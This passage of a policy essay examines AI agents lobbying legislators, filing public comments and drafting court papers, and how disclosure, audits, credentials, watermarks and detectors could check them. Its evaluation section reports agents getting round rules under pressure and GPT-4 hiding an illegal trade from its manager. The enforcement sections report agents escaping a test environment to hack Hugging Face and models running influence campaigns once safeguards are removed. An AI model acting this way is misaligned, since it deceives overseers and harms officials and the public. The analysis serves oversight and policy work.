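| Filing the lawsuit | Ask the principal first | It costs money, is hard to undo and needs a lawyer's signature | No |
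| Four hundred emails in one day | Ask the principal first | They take up officials' time and could damage the association's reputation | Yes, over where the limit should be |
| A message to an opponent who has a lawyer | Ask the principal first | It could upset settlement talks or break a lawyer's duties | Yes, over whether to refuse |
| The question "Are you an AI?" | Disclose | Denying it would be a lie | Only over disclosing it unasked |
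| The association's name | Disclose unasked | Officials need to know whose interests they are hearing about | Yes, because of anonymity |
| A boiler price with no source | Disclose unasked | Nobody else may know that the figure is a guess | Yes, over whom to tell |
| Research and drafting | Do it | A person still decides what to send | Only under OpenAI's lobbying ban |
| An accurate but one-sided argument | Do it | Officials expect advocacy and can hear the other side | Yes, over what it may leave out |

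The limit on volume is the most arbitrary entry. If the director has asked the agent to contact ten undecided legislators, it can email them without special permission, but it probably needs permission to send four hundred emails. Asking four hundred times would train the director to click "approve" without reading, so it would be better to ask once, with a list of the recipients, two or three sample emails and a note of any claims that vary between them.

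Whether an agent should message an opponent who has a lawyer depends on who is directing the agent. Suppose a tenants' group joins the lawsuit and hires a lawyer. Rule 4.2 forbids the association's lawyer to discuss the case with the group, or have an agent do so, unless the group's lawyer agrees. Without that consent, the agent should refuse the association's lawyer's request to send such a message. The rule doesn't bind the director, because the parties to a case may talk to each other. But a careless message could become evidence, so the agent should check before sending anything for the director.

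Requiring an agent to name its principal is harder to justify for individuals than for organisations. A tenant who complains about a landlord may fear eviction, and anonymous political speech has constitutional protection. The agent could write that it is acting for a tenant who doesn't want to be named, which is honest about the omission. An association spending money to change a rule has a much weaker reason to stay anonymous. If its director insists on anonymity, the agent should decline to send the email, though it could still help with the research. Some lobbyists would find that too strict, since the law wouldn't stop a human from sending the same message.

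The case for labeling every email as AI-written is weaker. The label can make readers distrust an honest letter, and a draft that a director has read and corrected is the association's own. But if nobody has read the message, the agent should disclose that it is an AI and that no person has checked what it wrote. In the EU, the first part of Article 50 already requires much of this for agents that correspond on their own.

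The agent should report an unsourced figure to the director before anything goes out, because the director can check it by phoning a boiler supplier. Telling the legislator is the fallback. If the agent is working alone and can't find a source, it should leave the number out or call it an estimate. A human lobbyist normally knows whether a number is made up, but an agent may not, so it should disclose its doubts even though human lobbyists don't advertise theirs.

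One-sided argument belongs near the bottom of the table because advocacy is the purpose of lobbying. The agent may stress the cost of new boilers and leave the health benefits to the tenants' group. But if it has found a subsidy that covers half the cost, it should refuse to write that landlords will have to pay $11,400 each, because that would be false. In court, it should also disclose binding decisions that go against the association, as a lawyer would have to.

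### How current models behave

The best published figures on fake grassroots campaigns come from Anthropic's tests of its own models in April 2026. One test used 600 election prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, about one mistake. Including legitimate requests was a good choice because a model that refused everything would have scored only 50%.

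The models did somewhat worse in longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations that use fake personas and fabricated content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. These failure rates matter when someone can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, a person who made ten would get at least one inappropriate response about 65% of the time with Sonnet 4.6 and 46% with Opus 4.7. These figures are only a rough guide, because attempts with the same request aren't really independent and Anthropic adds monitoring once a model is in use.

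Anthropic also tested whether its models would plan and run an influence campaign by themselves. With the usual training and safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. The models can therefore do much of this work, and they refuse mainly because of the training and safeguards that a provider chooses to add.

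Few people seem to ask Claude for this kind of help. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, which would be five conversations. The figures for American use come from Claude.ai, the consumer app, so they are weak evidence about companies that build campaign tools on the model. One such company could send more messages than thousands of people using the app.

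Models seem less reliable when a rule gets in the way of a goal. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested AI agents on procurement work. Under pressure to complete a task, agents found ways around the rules, and some signals from the organisation they worked for led them to weigh a rule's costs and benefits instead of following it. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure to perform and then hid its reasoning from its manager. The procurement agents mostly gave their excuses openly, which is a little reassuring because a director who read the log would find out about the workaround.

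*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found a similar pattern with MAC-Bench, a test that turns regulations into specific rules and checks every step an agent takes against them. It applies pressure through appeals to authority, urgency and sympathy, and by obscuring what is going on. Under pressure, agents often kept completing their tasks while their compliance fell sharply. Someone who judged the landlords' agent only by whether the heating rule was stopped would not notice such a drop in compliance. Part of the study used GPT-4o, now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

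Telling an agent to obey the law may not be enough. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) compared AI agents with people on tasks where they could choose copyrighted material. With neutral instructions, the two groups broke the rules about equally often. When both groups were explicitly told to respect intellectual property rights, the agents were substantially more likely than the people to choose copyrighted material. Adding "and keep it legal" to the director's five-word instruction may therefore have less effect on an AI agent than on a new employee.

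*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is probably the test closest to the landlords' problem. It gives agents harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, and compares their actions with a checklist based on EU law. It also tests whether agents act differently when given the text of the law and an order to comply. This is the right design for testing whether an agent will pursue a lawful goal by unlawful means, but it covers categories such as data protection, discrimination and scientific integrity rather than lobbying.

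Even without breaking a rule, an agent can fail its user by flattering them into pursuing a hopeless claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that eleven models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, and people trusted the flattering models more. The experiments involved personal disputes rather than lawsuits, but someone who is certain of being right and unwilling to make peace is more likely to sue. The effect resembles what Nippon alleges about Graciela Dela Torre.

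*DLawBench* (2026) tested legal advice by having models question a simulated client over several turns, then comparing their advice with both the client's story and the court record. Models sometimes accepted the client's version of events without checking it, then used real legal knowledge to support it, or invented support. Such advice is more dangerous than simple praise because it looks professional. For a tenant with a weak case, a useful agent would ask what the landlord is likely to say before drafting anything.

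Legal AI systems that search real databases can still cite a genuine case for something the court never decided, an error that *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) calls "misgrounding". An agent that refuses to cite cases it can't find would avoid inventing citations but could still make this mistake. It would also have to read the decision and quote the passage it relies on, so that the person who signs the filing can check the citation.

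None of these experiments gave an agent a membership list and told it to stop a proposed rule. Results on elections, purchasing or copyright may not carry over to a public consultation, where more comments look like success. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving an agent the names of three hundred simulated members, having only forty agree to comment, and telling the agent that the director wants a strong response. They could then count the comments it files beyond forty and check whether it names the association and what it reports to the director.

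## How could compliance be checked?

The best way to check what an AI agent has done is to compare its records with someone else's. An auditor could compare the log of the landlords' agent with the emails that legislators received, or ask the members named on its comments whether they approved those comments. Current rules require few of the records needed for this. Officials could also identify agents before they send anything, scan messages for signs of AI, or make senders pass a check before their messages are accepted. None of these methods is enough on its own.

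### How GAO audits lobbyists

GAO already audits a sample of federal lobbying reports each year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), its auditors randomly selected 101 of 71,497 quarterly reports, or about one in 700. They interviewed the lobbyists or their representatives and asked for documents to support the main entries.

GAO estimated that lobbyists could produce documents supporting the income or expenses in 94% of reports, all the issues listed in 87%, and all the individual lobbyists named in 80%. Most of the margins of error are 10 percentage points or less. Lobbyists have no legal duty to keep these documents, though the official guidance recommends keeping them for six years, so a missing document doesn't prove that a report is wrong.

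The audit reveals more when GAO can consult an outside source, because a lobbyist's own files might never show some omissions. GAO compared 160 reports of political contributions with the Federal Election Commission's database and estimated that 7% of all such reports left out at least one contribution. It also searched firms' websites and a commercial database, and estimated that 22% of quarterly reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government jobs.

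GAO doesn't look for lobbyists who failed to register, and the law doesn't require it to. If the landlords' association stays below the registration thresholds by having software do the work, this audit won't cover it.

Officials enforce lobbying disclosure rules mostly by sending reminders. When a registered lobbyist misses a report, congressional officials write to the lobbyist, and if they get no proper answer within 60 days, they refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. That office had received 12,391 referrals for 2016 to 2025, and in about 46% of them the lobbyist had since filed. Many of the rest involve people who no longer lobby for the firm. The office reported no civil or criminal actions in 2025, although civil penalties can reach $200,000 per violation.

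### Auditing an agent's log

AI agents could be audited in the same way only if their users had to keep logs. A useful log would contain the director's instructions, every message with its recipients and time, the source of each factual claim, and proof that each person named on a comment had approved it. It would also record when the director approved each message, since approving four hundred emails in nine seconds would be good evidence that nobody had read them.

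The association could edit its log before handing it over. Engineers can make this harder by adding a short code to each entry, calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry then invalidates every later code. If the association sends the latest code to an outside body each day, it can't quietly recalculate them all.

This protects the log from later changes but can't show that the log was complete to begin with. Agents sometimes act through channels that nobody set up for them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

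An auditor therefore needs an outside source here too, most obviously the officials' inboxes. The auditor could pick a hundred emails that legislators received from the association and look for each one in the log. Legislators might object because their inboxes also hold private emails from constituents, but their offices could search for the association's emails and hand over only those.

For comments, the auditor could pick names at random and ask the association for proof of consent. If 5% of the comments in a large campaign are false, a sample of 60 names has about a 95% chance of including at least one false comment. If only 1% are false, the same chance requires about 300 names. Because the association has to find the proof, this is much easier than what the Southern California air district tried, which depended on getting answers from strangers. The auditor should still phone a few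 members in case the association has forged the consent forms.

The log may also contain a draft lawsuit, the compromise the association would accept, and the names of its members. The auditor should have to keep all this confidential and publish only the findings. Even then, a demand for the membership list could conflict with *NAACP v. Alabama*. An independent auditor would be safer than the regulator whose rule the association opposes.

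GAO can draw a random sample because registered lobbyists are on a list, but no such list exists for AI agents that write to officials.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a list of AI agents for a different purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the bill as consumer protection for e-commerce. Warner released a draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), in June and introduced the bill in July. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

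The bill would give people the right to send an AI agent to a large online platform in their place. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under the June draft, a provider could register by attesting that it meets the requirements, and the FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The FTC could remove a provider whose agents broke the rules.

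The agent would owe its user something close to a human agent's duty of loyalty. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also need the user's express permission to pass its authority to another company's AI. Users could not waive these duties in the terms of service.

These duties protect the user from the agent, but officials also need protection from the user. An agent that files forged comments at its user's request may still be loyal to that user, and the draft contains no general duty to be honest with the people who receive an agent's messages.

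The rules on records have the same weakness. An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, but the user could also tell it to delete them. That right makes sense for someone's shopping history, but it would let the landlords' director erase the evidence an auditor needs.

The rules on revoking authority would be more useful. The FTC would have to make sure that users can easily withdraw an agent's permission and that platforms are told promptly when they do. If the regulator dropped the heating rule, the director could cancel the agent's authority everywhere at once, instead of relying on the agent to stop writing.

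It is less clear whether the registry would link an agent to a human being. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the registry as a list of providers that people can use to "establish human ownership". A summary of the draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says agents must make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. The draft itself requires "verifiable" requests and technical standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, but it doesn't expressly require an agent to name the person behind it. A shopping site can usually identify that person from the customer's account, but a legislator's office has no such account.

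### Extending the Act to legislatures and courts

The draft covers consumer services with more than 50 million monthly US customers, such as the largest social networks and shops. It might cover the email service that the landlords' agent uses, but not the legislator's inbox, a regulator's comment portal or a court's filing system. It comes closest to covering these with a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to "businesses and the Government" from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes.

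Extending the Act would require several changes besides adding public bodies to the definition of a platform. An agent would have to tell the office whom it represents, or that it represents a private individual who doesn't want to be named. The user could no longer delete the records until a fixed period had passed, and an auditor would need a right to see them. The Act would also have to forbid the agent to deceive the recipient.

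The FTC is also the wrong body to run such a system for Congress or the courts, because each house of Congress makes its own rules and courts decide how they accept filings. The FTC could keep the list of providers, and each institution could decide how to use it. The House of Representatives already has a separate channel of this kind, Communicating with Congress, through which advocacy vendors deliver campaign messages in a standard format.

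A separate entrance works only if agents use it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that take over a user's browser and act as the user. An agent that types into a legislator's ordinary web form looks like a constituent, whether or not the agent is registered. Offices could encourage use of the separate entrance, for example by replying faster to messages sent through it. Closing the ordinary form to everyone who uses an unregistered agent would be a bad idea, partly because it would shut out disabled people who rely on unusual software and because people have a right to petition without having to choose a government-approved product.

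### Identifying agents and people

Researchers have proposed more general ways to identify agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest attaching identifiers to agents' actions, monitoring agents and keeping logs of their activity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes linked digital credentials that identify the user and the agent and state what the user has allowed the agent to do. The credentials build on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another.

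The association's agent would digitally sign each email with a secret key, and the legislator's computer would check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature would show that the email came from that agent, that nobody had altered it on the way, and that the association had authorised the agent to write to legislators. It couldn't show that the boiler price was right or that three hundred members had agreed to anything. A missing signature would prove very little, since most honest emails don't have one.

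Identifiers are a greater risk for individuals than for associations. If a tenant's agent used the same identifier everywhere, a landlord who saw it on a court filing could use it to find the tenant's public comments and records requests. The agent could use a different identifier for each office, and its provider could keep a list that connects them and reveal it only under a court order. But the provider would then hold a record of all its users' dealings with the government, which hackers and governments would both want.

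Other proposals would let people prove that there is a person behind a message without revealing who it is. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes a system in which an issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single digital credential. Cryptography then lets them prove that they hold a credential without showing which one. The credential can produce a code that is different for each consultation but stays the same whenever its holder returns to that consultation. A regulator could therefore see that two comments on the heating rule came from one person, but couldn't connect them to that person's comments on something else.

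If a person lets an AI agent use the credential, it still shows that one person is behind the comment, which may be enough for a head count. An obvious place to try this would be H.R. 9643's requirement to verify that a human submitted the comment, although the credential proves only that its holder allowed the submission.

Credentials would make false comments more expensive to submit. Getting 20,000 comments past a puzzle meant to block bots costs about $60. If people rented out their credentials for $5 each, the same number of false comments would cost $100,000. But the broadband industry spent $4.2 million on its campaign against net neutrality, so the higher cost wouldn't stop everyone.

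Privacy suffers most when the issuer checks that applicants are real people. A government that uses passports or driving licences for this excludes people who don't have them, including some of the tenants most likely to live in cold flats. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting this data in Spain. And if officials start ignoring comments without a credential, people who distrust every issuer will lose the right they now have to get their comments considered.

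### California's verification tools

SB 1159 lets California agencies look for AI with a "disclosure verification tool" that meets the criteria in the state's AI Transparency Act, according to the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis. Such a tool will probably do little to help with written comments.

CalMatters (2026) reproduces SB 1000, which amended the AI Transparency Act in September 2026. Companies that make generative AI systems available in California must embed a hidden marker in the images, video and audio that their systems create or substantially alter. The marker includes the names of the company and the system, and the date and time. The companies must also provide a free tool that reads it. SB 1000 removed an exemption for systems with a million or fewer monthly users. The law's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but the marker and tool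 requirements don't cover text.

The companies' detection tools could help a regulator check a video recorded for a hearing. If a tool finds a marker in a video of a shivering tenant, that is strong evidence that AI created or altered it, but the video may still be fake if no tool finds one. Each company's tool only has to recognise content from that company's own systems, so the regulator might have to try several. The tools don't normally reveal personal information, so the regulator wouldn't learn from them who made the video.

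Text can carry hidden marks too, and the EU's AI Act requires them. One method slightly changes how often a model chooses certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern that remains when the text is copied into a web form. Rewriting the text with another model can weaken or remove the pattern, and a short comment may contain too few words for the pattern to be detected.

### What a detector can't detect

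If a submission carries no marker, an agency could use software that estimates from the writing whether AI produced it. Even a detector that sounds accurate can give poor results. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 comments, of which 5% are falsely attributed, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging only 2% of the genuine comments. It would flag 6,400 comments, and 1,900 of them, about 30%, would be genuine.

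| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely attributed | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Genuine | 1,900 | 93,100 | 95,000 |
| Total | 6,400 | 93,600 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,400 flagged comments, 1,900 (about 30%) are genuine. An agency that deleted every flagged comment would remove these real people's comments and still keep 500 forgeries. The genuine share of flagged comments rises as forgery becomes rarer. If only 1% of all comments were forged, 69% of the flagged ones would be genuine.

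The detector would be more useful for estimating how many comments were false. If the agency knew both error rates, it could calculate from the 6,400 flags that about 5,000 comments were false, without accusing anyone. The Stanford researchers used a similar approach to estimate AI use across whole courts. But error rates can change between campaigns and with the detector's settings.

The example is also too generous, because it assumes that the detector finds false attribution, while real detectors look for AI writing. Suppose that 40% of the genuine commenters used AI to write, and that AI wrote 80% of the forgeries. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 38,000 genuine comments and 4,000 false ones. About 90% of the flagged comments would come from people who had done nothing wrong, and the detector would miss the 1,000 forgeries written by hand or copied from a template.

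The text an AI writes for someone doesn't show whether that person consented to it. The same draft could carry the name of a tenant who approved it or one who has never heard of it. To tell which, someone has to ask the tenants or look at a record of what they approved.

Detectors may also misjudge some groups more often than others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-written. Newer detectors may do much better, but an agency should check this before using one on comments from immigrant tenants.

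Submission records are often more useful than a comment's text. A thousand comments sent from one computer in ten minutes deserve a closer look, whatever their style. But a campaign platform might have sent them in a batch for real people, so staff should treat the pattern as a reason to contact the people named on the comments, not as proof of forgery.

### Checks before a message arrives

An office can also check messages as they come in. These checks are cheaper than an investigation and give an answer before the decision, but each establishes only one narrow fact.

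| Check | What it shows | Cost to the office | Real people it may exclude | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation email | Someone with access to the inbox clicked a link | Low | People who miss the email or don't use email | Create new addresses |
| Verified account | An identified person opened the account | High | People without documents or who need anonymity | Borrow, buy or steal accounts |
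| Citation check | A cited case exists | Low to moderate | Almost nobody, if it only gives a warning | Cite a real case that doesn't support the point |
| Rate limit | How much one account is sending | Low | Large organisations and people who share a connection | Open more accounts |

The UK Parliament's petitions website counts a signature only after the signer clicks a link in a confirmation email. In June 2016, officials still had to remove about 77,000 apparently fraudulent signatures from a petition for a second referendum on EU membership. An AI agent with access to an inbox can also click the link itself. The landlords' agent could confirm anything sent to the association's address, but it couldn't confirm comments in the members' names if the links went to their private addresses, unless the members had connected those inboxes to it.

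Many real people would fail to answer a confirmation email, so an agency shouldn't discard unconfirmed comments. It could read every comment for new arguments but include only confirmed ones in any head count. That would satisfy its duty to consider relevant points, and a tenant who missed the email would only be left out of the count.

Verified accounts give better evidence of who is commenting. They suit people who deal with an office regularly, such as lawyers who file in federal court. A tenant who wants to comment once may spend longer proving their identity than writing the comment. Accounts also create a database of who said what to the government, and anyone who steals a password can use the account holder's name.

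Citation checks have the fewest drawbacks. A court's filing system could look up each cited case when someone uploads a document and warn them about any it can't find. Free Law Project, a nonprofit, has offered a free tool for looking up citations since 2024. The system shouldn't reject the filing automatically, because a citation may contain a typing error or refer to a decision too recent for the database. Someone might also trust a bad brief because the system found every case it cites.

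Rate limits address only volume. If a portal accepted ten comments an hour from each account, the landlords' agent would need 30 hours to file 300 from one account, but it could open 30 accounts and finish in an hour. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would let platforms charge a reasonable fee to agents that exceed a set volume of requests. If a government office charged for comments, it would discourage poor tenants long before it discouraged an industry group. The office could instead ask anyone who wants to exceed the limit to submit the comments as one file, with a contact name and the consent records.

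### Who would enforce the checks?

Judges are in the strongest position to enforce compliance because they know who signed a filing and can fine that person, strike the document or refuse further filings. They can do this without identifying the software.

For lobbying, GAO can find errors but can't punish anyone, so enforcement falls to the US Attorney's Office. The office has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and it brings in prosecutors when needed. Officials told GAO that this staff was enough to enforce the present law. The same staff probably couldn't audit thousands of agent logs.

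The draft AI AGENT Act would let the FTC enforce it against providers, and each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are set. California's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue AI companies that break the AI Transparency Act for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. SB 1159's ban on false representation applies to the person using the software rather than the company behind it, but sets no penalty of its own.

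All the rules aimed at providers become weak if the director downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and runs it on the association's own computer. There is then no company to monitor the agent, keep a log outside the association's control or cancel the account. The director can also remove safeguards and markers, or hire someone to do it.

Legislators have tried to fill this gap. Under the June draft, someone who runs an agent for themselves counts as a provider and would have to register with the FTC before using the new entrances to platforms. But someone planning to forge comments won't register and doesn't need those entrances. SB 1000 requires an AI company to act within 72 hours if it knows that an "identifiable" licensee has modified its system to break the marking rules. The company can end the licence, or it can notify the licensee and, if the licensee doesn't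 comply, report them to the attorney general. But the law doesn't require the company to monitor licensees, and an anonymous person who downloaded the model isn't identifiable.

The association is still easy to find because it has an office, a bank account and members who may complain. A rule that makes it keep consent records applies whether its agent runs on a provider's servers or on a computer in its own office. Enforcers should therefore focus mainly on the organisations that benefit from a campaign and pay for it.

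That fails when nobody knows who the organisation is. Investigators can follow payments and demand records from internet companies, but this is slow. New York's attorney general published findings about the net neutrality comments in 2021, more than three years after the Federal Communications Commission voted to repeal the rules. A forger abroad may never face a penalty.

In those cases, the office that receives the comments has to protect its own decision. A board facing a close vote and 20,000 unexpected emails could postpone the vote for two weeks while staff phoned a random sample of the people named in the emails. It would need a good response rate, which means collecting phone numbers when people comment and calling back those who don't answer. The board could do this without knowing who sent the emails or what software they used.
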